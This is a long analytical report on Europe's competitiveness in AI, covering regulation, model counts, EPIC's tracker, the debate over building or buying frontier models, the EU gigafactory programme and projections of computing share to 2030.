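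Critics of EU regulation argue that it makes building models slower, riskier and more expensive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. Text from the internet contains a lot of personal data, so developers must justify collecting it and handle requests from the people concerned. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

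Legal work of this kind costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. American companies must follow the same rules to sell in the EU, but they can launch at home first and enter Europe later. A European start-up usually has to comply in its first market. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024), which compared their use of cloud services with that of similar American companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect and that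 the number of new ones fell by half.

These effects are large enough to make it plausible that the GDPR also slowed some AI companies, but neither study measured AI models. Companies that store less customer data have less material for training advertising or fraud detection systems, whereas language models learn mainly from public text. The GDPR could still have hurt Europe indirectly, by preventing the growth of data-rich companies that might later have built models.

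The timing is strong evidence against regulation as the original cause. The United States produced more notable models than Europe for years before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU27 still had 21 in 2023. The sharp fall in 2024 came before developers had to meet any of the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Investors may have reacted earlier, since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but they did not abandon Mistral AI, which released its most successful group of models in 2024.

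Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on regulation as the main cause. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after Brexit but is outside the AI Act, and its model count fell as well. Switzerland is outside both laws and had no notable models in 2024 or 2025. China has required developers to register public chatbots and follow strict content rules since 2023, but its output still grew.

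The EU has begun to loosen its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also proposed making it easier to train AI on personal data. The delays came too late to affect the model counts up to 2025. They mainly help companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and lending, rather than developers of general-purpose models, so they are unlikely to reveal much about whether the Act holds those developers back.

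### Which causes the evidence supports

DeepMind provides the best evidence for separating these causes. Its researchers worked in London with European salaries, British labour law and, from 2018, the GDPR. These conditions did not stop the laboratory from producing leading models for a decade after an owner with enough money and chips took over. However, it is only one laboratory, and British labour law is looser than German or French law.

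Google supplied both capital and computing power, so even this case can't show which mattered more. Chips cost money, investors pay for them when they expect customers, and customers choose developers that already have good models. The effect of having a large technology company is just as hard to separate from the effects of capital and computing power, because Google, Alibaba and LG each provide both. A Federal Reserve comparison of advanced economies (2025) finds that competition in research has increased, while American strengths in what it calls core AI enablers remain durable.

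The evidence is weaker on why Europe has no such company. Labour law, the fragmented market, limited venture capital and the loss of ambitious founders are all plausible explanations. They affected many of the same countries over the same decades, so none of the available studies can show how much each contributed.

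## What do the trends say about Europe's competitiveness?

Businesses in the EU27 appear to have adopted AI at about the same rate as American businesses, despite Europe's small share of leading AI models. That share is a better indicator of who earns money from AI and who can withdraw access to it, and Europe is in a weak position on both. European politicians and company heads disagree about whether this justifies building frontier models in Europe.

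### From counts to economic strength

To be competitive in AI, an economy has to create value from the technology and keep a good part of that value. Publication counts are a poor guide to who keeps it, because anyone can use published research. If a laboratory in Munich publishes a better way to train models, a company in California can use it the next day for free. Europe published more AI papers than any other region for much of the period since 2000, but it has no equivalent of Google or OpenAI.

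Patents are more directly linked to income than publications are, since an owner can charge for a licence or keep rivals out of a market. But some leading developers, such as OpenAI, hardly rely on patents. Models have an even more direct link to income, because their developers can sell access to them. A count of models, though, leaves out what other companies earn by building products on those models.

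Relative to population, Singapore publishes the most AI papers, South Korea has the most AI patents and the United States has the most large-scale models, according to EPIC. This suggests that the three counts don't all reflect the same underlying strength, because if they did, the same economy should be at or near the top of each.

### The AI Competitiveness Tracker

The tracker that EPIC released with the IDEAS Research Institute in November 2026 covers much more than models, papers and patents. In *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), EPIC describes itself as an independent Brussels think tank that aims to strengthen Europe's competitiveness. It therefore has some interest in drawing attention to gaps, though the tracker's figures come from other organisations.

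The method is simple. For each of 17 indicators, EPIC takes a recent published figure for the EU27 and divides it by the American one. Some indicators come in two versions, so there are 19 percentages, including these:

| Indicator | EU27 as a share of the US level |
| --- | --- |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 113% |
| Generative AI use by individuals | 109% |
| Business adoption of AI | 101% |
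| AI papers per person | 79% |
| Retention of top AI researchers | 68% |
| Research and development spending, relative to GDP | 66% |
| AI researchers and engineers, relative to population | 33% |
| AI patents per person | 16% |
| Large-scale AI models per person | at most 9% |
| Private AI investment, relative to GDP | at least 5% |

The EU27 does well in education and in using AI. It does worst at the stage between them, where companies need money and chips to turn research into models.

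Adjusting for population changes some of these results considerably. The EU27 published 59.6 AI papers per million people in 2024, compared with an implied rate of about 75 for the United States. These rates correspond to about 26,800 European papers and 25,700 American ones, so the EU27 is behind per person but slightly ahead in total. Figures per person are more useful for comparing living standards, but totals matter more for building a frontier model because a training run needs the same number of chips whatever the country's size.

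The tracker mixes totals with per-person figures. It compares data-centre capacity in total gigawatts, which puts the EU27 at 31% of the American level. Per person, the figure would be about 23%. The data also come from different years between 2023 and 2026, and the patent figure apparently covers 14 years. The simple average of the 19 percentages, 44%, means little because it counts AI chips twice and gives engineering graduates as much weight as investment.

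Business adoption of AI is the most important indicator for this question and one of the least certain. *Impact of AI Adoption and Innovation on EU Global Competitiveness* (Csernatoni, 2025) put the share of EU firms using AI at only about 13%, behind the United States and China. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported 20% for 2025, so Europe may have caught up since. But Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten workers, while the US Census Bureau's regular survey includes smaller firms, which tend to use AI less. If EPIC compares those two surveys, its figure of 101% makes the EU27 look better than it is. EPIC warns that definitions differ between sources.

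Microsoft estimated the figure for individuals. EPIC could not check it against official surveys, because at least one side has no published value. Neither indicator measures how much people do with AI, so a firm that occasionally translates an email with a chatbot may count the same as one that has reorganised its factory around AI.

Another scorecard, IW Köln's *AI competitiveness*, covers research, business use and infrastructure but adds AI literacy and public attitudes. There is no agreed list of what makes an economy competitive in AI, so an overall ranking depends heavily on which factors it includes. EPIC's tracker shows where the EU27 stands but has no trends yet, so only later editions can show whether the EU27 is catching up.

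### The dispute over building or using models

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the case for using AI, saying that Europe could "draw the greatest value" from frontier technology without developing it. In *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) call this a major shift from her 2025 address, in which she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

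Von der Leyen's argument depends on Europe's existing industries having data and expertise that a general-purpose model lacks. The best uses of AI in factories or hospitals could therefore be European even if the model is not. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Von der Leyen also has a political reason to focus on adoption, because Europe is already doing well on it if the tracker is right, whereas a European frontier model would take a lot of money and could easily fail.

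Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, goes further. He thinks Europe should put no effort into a frontier laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*, points out that Legora runs entirely on models it buys from American companies. Junestrand has an interest in the outcome, since money that Europe does not spend on a laboratory could go to companies like his, but a good European laboratory would also give Legora another supplier to bargain with. He has also called software sovereignty "kind of an excuse" for companies that are afraid to compete globally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*.

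Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, replied in October with an essay, "Build or surrender". He argued that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and how long each version stays available. The internet is different because it runs on open standards that nobody owns. He warned that Europe would get "leftovers" and that applications built on foreign models would cause a "big trade balance problem" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

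Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, said software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, he said, that money goes to the United States.

Both men would gain from more support for European models. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and needs to raise more capital. DeepL trains its own translation models and competes with general-purpose models from much larger American companies. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, came out on the same day as Mensch's essay and also called for more AI investment. Some of them run companies that could benefit from that investment too.

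### Who keeps the income from AI?

Mensch's main evidence is that European companies pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, about 1.4% of the EU's GDP. This is a gross figure, and the services may well be worth more to customers than they cost. European providers would also have to buy American chips, so replacing the American ones would keep only part of the money in Europe.

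The history of cloud computing supports Mensch more than the total does. Synergy Research Group, a market-research company, estimated in 2025 that European providers' share of their home market had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then levelled off. European companies adopted the cloud, but most of the market went to American providers.

The wider productivity record offers evidence on both sides of whether Europe can make up for failing to produce technology by buying it. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* repeats Mario Draghi's argument that the technology sector explains most of the productivity gap with the United States. In fifty years, nobody has built an EU company worth over €100 billion from scratch. This suggests that buying technology was not enough. But Draghi also found that productivity outside the technology sector had grown about as fast in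 the EU as in the United States over two decades. European banks and carmakers using American software apparently kept pace with their American counterparts, but Europe missed out on the income of the technology sector itself.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 12,000 European and American firms and estimated that adopting AI raised the labour productivity of EU firms by about 4%, with no fall in employment. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were greater where firms also invested in software, data and training. The study does not show how much more firms would gain if the model came from Europe.

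Kutylowski's example shows how the two sides can disagree about the same transaction. Suppose a German company stops spending €100,000 on an engineer and spends €20,000 on an American model that does the same work. The engineer loses a salary, and Europe's imports rise by €20,000, as Mensch and Kutylowski point out. But the company saves €80,000, which it can keep as profit or pass on to customers, and the engineer may find other work. Whether Europe as a whole is better off depends mostly on what happens to the engineer and the €80,000.

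European AI applications can also earn money abroad. If, hypothetically, Legora sold a $100 subscription to a law firm in New York and paid $30 of it to an American model developer, Europe's trade balance would improve by $70. Foreign models therefore do not have to cause a trade problem. A problem would arise if Europeans also bought their AI applications from abroad, or if model developers could raise their prices until application companies kept little of the revenue.

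Implement Consulting Group's *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025) estimates that producing more AI could be worth €200 billion to Europe, with 75% of it in applications and services. That would leave €50 billion for everything else, including models and data centres. The estimate favours Junestrand's view, although it is only a consultancy's forecast of what Europe could earn.

Investors evidently do not think that all the value in AI is in applications. They valued Mistral at €21 billion in September 2026, when Legora, one of Europe's largest AI application companies, was in talks to raise money at about $8.5 billion. Mistral is therefore worth more than twice as much as Legora, even though its models trail the leading ones. However, two companies are a small sample, and Mistral sells more than access to models.

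Who benefits most from AI models depends largely on how easily customers can change them. Cloud customers often find it hard to leave because their data and software are tied to one provider. The search engine Ecosia, by contrast, changed models twice in 2026. If other customers can switch that easily, no developer can charge much more than its rivals, and most of the benefit goes to users. But switching may be much harder for a company whose AI agents have spent years learning its internal procedures than for a search engine.

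### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so European customers lost access for about 19 days. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) reports Mensch's point that the decision was made neither in Europe nor for European reasons.

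This shows that such a loss can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it will happen or how much it will cost. The order covered two models, so most customers could presumably switch to older ones or to another company's. It was also not a deliberate attempt to pressure Europe, which could last longer and cover more suppliers.

As a rough calculation, suppose a weaker European model costs a company *c* a day in lost quality, and suddenly losing its usual model costs *L* a day. If a 19-day interruption happened every year, using the European model all the time would cost 365*c* and save 19*L*, so it would save money overall only if *L* were more than about 19 times *c*. That could be true for a hospital or a bank's security team, but probably not for a marketing department. For most users, keeping a second model ready would be cheaper than giving up the better one all year.

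Delays are a more regular consequence of dependence. Stanciuc reports that over the past year, European customers repeatedly got the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models later than American companies and cybersecurity authorities did. When asked, Junestrand agreed that this was absolutely a competitive disadvantage, although his company depends on those models and he opposes building a European alternative. Nobody has published the length of the delays, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

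A European frontier model would reduce these risks without removing them. The US government could not withdraw a model that Mistral had already trained and was running in France. But Mistral needs Nvidia chips to train the next one. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China and could in principle do the same to Europe.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* therefore argues that sovereignty is about leverage and choice, not ownership. The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, the founder of the American cloud company Oracle, who would not benefit if Europe tried to replace American suppliers. Nicole Lemke of Interface takes a middle position. She thinks Europe does not have to win the race to build larger models but needs enough technical depth to keep an advantage in applications.

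### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model offers good protection against a sudden loss of access, because a company that has downloaded the parameters can keep running them on its own computers whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. The company can also inspect and adapt the model, which it cannot do with a closed one. If it uses a European host, as Ecosia does, much of the money it spends on running the model goes to a European business.

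The protection applies only to the version the company already has, and the developer still decides whether, when and under what licence to release the next one. KIberblick points out that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash have licence conditions that their developers could change in the next version. Mensch objects that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence."

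He is right, but the same applies to his own customers. When Mistral presented Large 4 as an open-weight model, it had not yet released the weights or named a licence. KIberblick observes that a company in Cologne using a model from Paris still depends on another company's model. But EU law governs the supplier, which is a real advantage for a company worried about an order from Washington or Beijing. KIberblick recommends that companies judge their dependence by what it would cost to switch. They can lower that cost by writing software that works with several models and testing a replacement in advance.

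Falling back on open-weight models means accepting lower quality, because the best of them are several months behind the best closed models. A company is therefore fairly safe for now unless it needs the newest model, for example to find security flaws before attackers do.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

The most widely discussed warning about European dependence appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before Anthropic's models went offline. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) outlines a fictional account of the next five years:

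- In 2027, criminals use a powerful open-weight model for a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI are the worst hit, and the United States and China both ban open-weight frontier models.
- In 2028, the United States forces the Netherlands to restrict exports to China by ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for producing advanced chips.
- In 2029, a shortage of computing power leads the United States to ration frontier AI by country. Most of Europe gets a lower priority.
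- In 2030, foreign companies that use AI better than their European rivals outcompete them or buy them up.
- In 2031, the United States demands control of ASML, and Europe has nothing left to bargain with.

The writers include AI policy researchers, an investor and a researcher who works at Google DeepMind. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) states that they worked mostly in their free time, took no money from the AI industry and did not intend the story as a prediction. A long chain of events is unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each of the five stages had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance of happening. The writers make the weaker claim that Europe could end up in this kind of position by some route.

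Unlike Mensch, they think it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models, and they argue that it should make itself indispensable instead. Their proposals include building tens of gigawatts of new computing capacity in Europe, forming an alliance with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, making it easier to reorganise jobs while supporting displaced workers, and focusing on robotics and industrial AI. American companies would help build the data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

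The June withdrawal made the scenario's premise about access more believable, though losing two models for 19 days is far from permanent rationing. The premise that Europe falls behind partly because it adopts AI more slowly looks weaker, since business adoption in the EU27 is level with the United States, according to the tracker. The scenario could still be right if European companies use AI less intensively, which the tracker cannot show.

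Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that the scenario treats access to the latest American models as worth almost any concession, including energy and permitting incentives for large American cloud companies. She also considers it dangerous to use those models in Europe's factories, a view close to the opposite of von der Leyen's plan.

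The writer and consultant Jo Caudron rejects both the scenario's goal and its method. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he argues that Europe should stop chasing the most powerful models and concentrate on spreading useful ones through the economy. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes would do more for transport. Caudron advises companies on this kind of change, so he too is recommending something close to his own business.

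Caudron also argues that American-built data centres would deepen Europe's dependence, because American law would still apply to the companies running them. He cites the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but those laws mainly let American authorities obtain data, so they do not by themselves show that Washington could switch a data centre off. The June order is better evidence for his point, since it stopped a service that European customers were already using.

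It gives less support to another of his claims, that no superpower could use AI as a weapon against other countries without bringing down the world order. The United States withdrew two leading models for almost three weeks, and the world order did not collapse. The withdrawal order may not have been aimed at Europe, but it suggests that the consequences of a limited restriction would be small enough for a country to impose one.

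His argument about usefulness is more convincing for everyday work. Ecosia found Mistral's models too weak, but it evidently didn't need the best ones available. The Ferrari comparison fits cybersecurity less well, because a defender needs a model that can match whatever attackers are using.

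## Could Europe's share recover by 2030?

If companies build most of what they have announced, Europe will probably have between 5% and 8% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2030, compared with about 5% now. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants 15%, which would take about two and a half times the announced capacity. Even that much capacity might not produce many more European models, because American companies could rent much of it. The forecast of 5% to 8% covers the continent, including the United Kingdom and Norway, whereas the EU's plans apply to the EU27.

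### The AI gigafactories

The EU's largest project is a group of up to seven AI gigafactories, which companies would build and run with public support. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened the bidding on 30 July 2026 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the gigafactories to start operating within 18 months, which suggests a start in the second half of 2028.

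The usual figure for the cost is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to DW (2026). Most of the money is still uncertain. When the bidding opened, only about €1 billion was committed, as Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains where the rest of the public share should come from:

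| Source | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current EU budget | €1bn | committed |
| Member states, first phase | at least €1bn | some national budgets still pending |
| Next EU budget, from 2028 | €4bn | depends on the budget's adoption |
| Member states, second phase | about €4bn | assumes that they match the EU again |
| Private investors | €20bn | bidders have to raise it |

The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a centre is running, rather than pay for construction directly. The EU will spend at most the equivalent of 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, and member states must contribute at least as much. Operators therefore have to raise all the money first, but they can show lenders a guaranteed customer.

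To qualify, a gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centres, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In 2025 the Commission described gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. But w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* reports that the first phase requires at most twice as many chips as the largest existing centre, and the second phase four times as many. The gigafactories that open in 2028 may therefore be about half their planned size, and the second phase depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted.

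The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has already slipped. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved it again, to 4 February 2027, but only for Lot 1. Lot 1 covers up to four centres, each with up to €100 million in EU funding, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Lot 2 kept its December deadline. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) later reported an extension to 30 December, which must apply to Lot 2 because Lot 1 already had until February.

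The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because they often submit large bids just before a deadline. The second delay is more worrying because it came from governments. EuroHPC JU said member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money.

If EuroHPC JU takes as long to choose the Lot 1 winners as it first planned, it will not name them before spring 2027, and their centres will open in late 2028 or later. An 18-month schedule is also ambitious for Europe, since a data centre in Germany reportedly takes 42 months to build. Bidders that already have a site and grid connection have a much better chance of meeting the schedule.

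### The envoy's blueprint

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the Commission a blueprint proposing ten initiatives. He had planned to deliver a full report in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was advancing so fast, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Each initiative has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. So far the Commission has said only that it will review them.

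The blueprint's main target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. It also proposes a European chip-design company and European models for research and cybersecurity, as B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports.

Snabe warns that Europe has 12 to 18 months to act. The blueprint, as worded in B.T., says Europe is far behind in developing AI and gives it this time to build enough momentum to be among the leaders in using industrial AI responsibly. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) describes the deadline more broadly, as the time left to catch up. The period ends between November 2027 and May 2028, probably before any gigafactory opens.

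In September, a group that included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same 15% target for the same year. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the group wants willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML's chip-making machines, as leverage.

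The blueprint is, however, far more ambitious than the EU's 2025 plan. heise online's *EU Commission* reported that year that the Commission wanted to triple AI capacity in data centres over five to seven years, which means growing by 17% to 25% a year. The blueprint's goal is to triple Europe's *share*, so Europe would have to triple its capacity and also match the growth in the rest of the world.

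### What a 15% share would take

Europe's share of world capacity would triple in four years if its annual growth factor were 3^(1/4), or about 1.32, times the world's. World capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so Europe's would need to grow about 4.3-fold a year.

The table starts from EPIC's figures for 2026, which imply about 27.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 1.4 million in the EU27:

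| World growth per year | European growth needed | World capacity in 2030 | 15% of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2 billion | 490 million |
| 2.2-fold | 2.9-fold | 640 million | 96 million |
| 1.65-fold | 2.2-fold | 200 million | 30 million |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly too high. At today's 1.7 kilowatts each, 3.2 billion H100-equivalents would need about 5,500 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use. Even if chips became five times as efficient, they would need 1,100 gigawatts.

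In *Compute Forecast*, a companion to the Europe 2031 scenario by the same writers, growth slows for another reason. It falls from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of the machines that print advanced chips. World capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031, an average of about 1.65-fold a year, which is the rate in the last row. The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work per watt, so computing capacity should grow faster than power use.

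Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would provide 3.5 million H100-equivalents if each chip matched five H100s, which is a guess for hardware bought around 2028. This would more than triple the EU27's present capacity, but it is only about a ninth of what a 15% share requires in the slowest-growth case and less than 4% of what it requires in the middle case.

At the same price of €30 billion for 3.5 million H100-equivalents, reaching 15% would cost about €250 billion in the slowest case and €800 billion in the middle one. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen called in November for €500 billion of investment in computing power. That is about the right amount for the target, but the gigafactory programme is much too small.

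Slower world growth makes the target cheaper to reach, but not necessarily easier. If growth slows because chips are scarce, Europe can gain share only by getting chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. Europe 2031 assumes that a successful European effort would take about nine percentage points of share from the United States and 1.5 from China, with most of the rest coming from countries such as the United Arab Emirates. American companies would have to put many of their data centres in Europe, or chip makers would have to favour European buyers.

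### Forecasts of Europe's share

Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of AI data centre capacity will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031. It expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, based on a list of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. A 15% share of the 370-gigawatt total forecast for 2031 would be about 55 gigawatts, so Europe would need another 34 on top of everything already announced.

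The fall after 2028 may be partly due to the method. The world total is a projection of how many chips factories can make, so it includes data centres that nobody has planned yet. The European total includes only projects that companies have already announced, and few have announced what they will open in 2031. Europe 2031 says that its list may leave out secret or unannounced projects, but that cancellations should roughly offset them.

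If one or two projects are cancelled, Europe could lose much of its growth. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 projects in the same data and finds that the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity. France alone has more than a third, mainly because of a SoftBank data centre and a campus for Mistral. The list might also count some capacity twice, since a planned Dutch centre could become one of the EU's gigafactories.

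AI World forecasts that European computing capacity will grow about 15-fold by 2031, but that American capacity will grow just as fast, so Europe would be no closer to catching up. Europe 2031 also predicts that other countries will overtake Europe. Large projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, although some may never open.

All of this assumes that demand for AI computing keeps growing. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the 15% target sounds modest only because of its assumption about demand. If demand falls short, Europe could spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres that stand half empty. American companies would face the same risk, but they have more profits from other businesses to absorb the losses.

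### Mistral and the United Kingdom

Mistral is the main European developer with plans for its own large computing capacity. It raised about €3 billion in September 2026, and Constantin reports that it plans to increase its capacity sixfold within a year. That would be faster than the 4.3-fold growth that a 15% share could require, but the plan covers only one year and starts from a much smaller base than the leading American laboratories have.

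If Mistral started the year with 20,000 H100-equivalents, it would end it with 120,000. That would be enough to train a model the size of the leading ones of 2025 in about four months, but less than 0.3% of the world's capacity. The new funding would not pay for a gigafactory, which the Commission expects to cost at least €4–5 billion, so Mistral will have to borrow, rent or raise more.

In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the British government promised to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year, slower than the world's current rate. The government also estimated in 2025 that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. If companies build that much and fill it with AI chips, the United Kingdom would have a little under 2% of the world total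 projected in Europe 2031, compared with 1.2% now.

### Who would use the new capacity?

More data centres in Europe will not automatically lead to more European models. Most of Europe's AI computing capacity is in the Nordic countries, but none of them produced a notable model in 2024 or 2025. Companies build there largely because power is cheap and clean, and their customers can use the chips from anywhere.

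The gigafactories could follow the same pattern. Open Future points out that the bidding rules allow large American cloud companies to act as anchor customers, especially in the first phase. Services those companies sell from their part of a gigafactory may not have to meet its sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few big customers must present a plan with dates for attracting more European customers, but a plan does not guarantee European demand.

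The rule has a practical purpose. Few European companies are big enough to fill a centre that costs €4 billion or more, so some gigafactories might never be built without American tenants. Hosting them would bring Europe jobs, tax revenue and some political leverage, but the models trained there would mostly count as American.

The publicly funded share is more promising for European developers. If the EU paid the equivalent of 17% of the equipment cost and the member states together paid the same, they might get the use of about a third of a centre. On the same assumptions about chips as before, that would be roughly 165,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model the size of the leading ones of 2025 in about three months if one developer had the whole share. But leading models will be much larger by 2028, and public bodies will more likely divide the share among many users, because the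 programme aims to serve researchers, public authorities, start-ups and small companies.

Europe would still depend on American hardware even with the gigafactories. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to chips.

### Earlier promises

In 2018 the Commission set a goal of more than €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment across the EU during the 2020s. It is unclear whether the EU has met it. Private investment in Europe outside the United Kingdom was about $15 billion (€13 billion) in 2025, which falls short. But that figure excludes public money and what companies spend on their own research, both of which could count towards the goal. A broad enough definition of AI investment would probably put the EU above €20 billion.

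The gigafactory timetable has slipped. In April 2025, the Commission planned to open the bidding in the last quarter of that year, according to Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* later gave the date as February 2026 or after. The bidding opened on 30 July 2026, seven months after the end of the promised quarter, and the Lot 1 deadline has since moved by another 12 weeks. One reason for the delay is that the EU did not adopt the necessary regulation until early 2026. The plan also grew in the meantime, from up to five centres for €20 billion to up to seven for €30 billion.

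Together these delays come to almost ten months, which matters more in AI than in most public works. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, it almost doubles in ten months, so a centre of fixed size that opens ten months late provides about half the share of world capacity it would have provided on time.

The EU also has a wider plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but the Europe 2031 group argues that much of the money is repackaged and spread over several years, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*. American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on AI infrastructure.

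### Why the model count is hard to project

Extending Europe's yearly count of notable models to 2030 gives absurd results. A straight line through the first counts of three for 2024 and two for 2025 reaches zero in 2027 and minus three in 2030. A constant percentage decline from 25 in 2023 leaves almost no models by 2028.

Numbers this small also vary a lot by chance. Suppose European developers release an average of 2.5 notable models a year, independently of one another. The probability of exactly *k* models in a year is 2.5^*k* × e^(−2.5) / *k*!. This gives an 8% chance of no models and an 11% chance of five or more, so Europe's total could go from zero to five without any change in its underlying strength. A count of two is consistent with a long-run average between about 0.2 and 7 a year. For the American count of 50, the corresponding range is about 37 to 66.

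The real uncertainty is even larger because the releases are not independent. When one company makes nearly all the models, as Mistral did in 2024, its release schedule can determine the total. Epoch AI's later additions to the 2024 figure could also change any trend line that starts in that year.

Shares of publications are easier to project because they are based on tens of thousands of papers. If the EU27's share in Hung's figures falls by the same proportion between 2025 and 2030 as it did in the previous five years, it will be about 9% in 2030. This projection could also be wrong, but a single company could not change the share much.

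If the world keeps producing about 100 notable AI models a year, Europe would need to produce about 15 of them for a 15% share. That would take five companies that each match Mistral's output in 2024.
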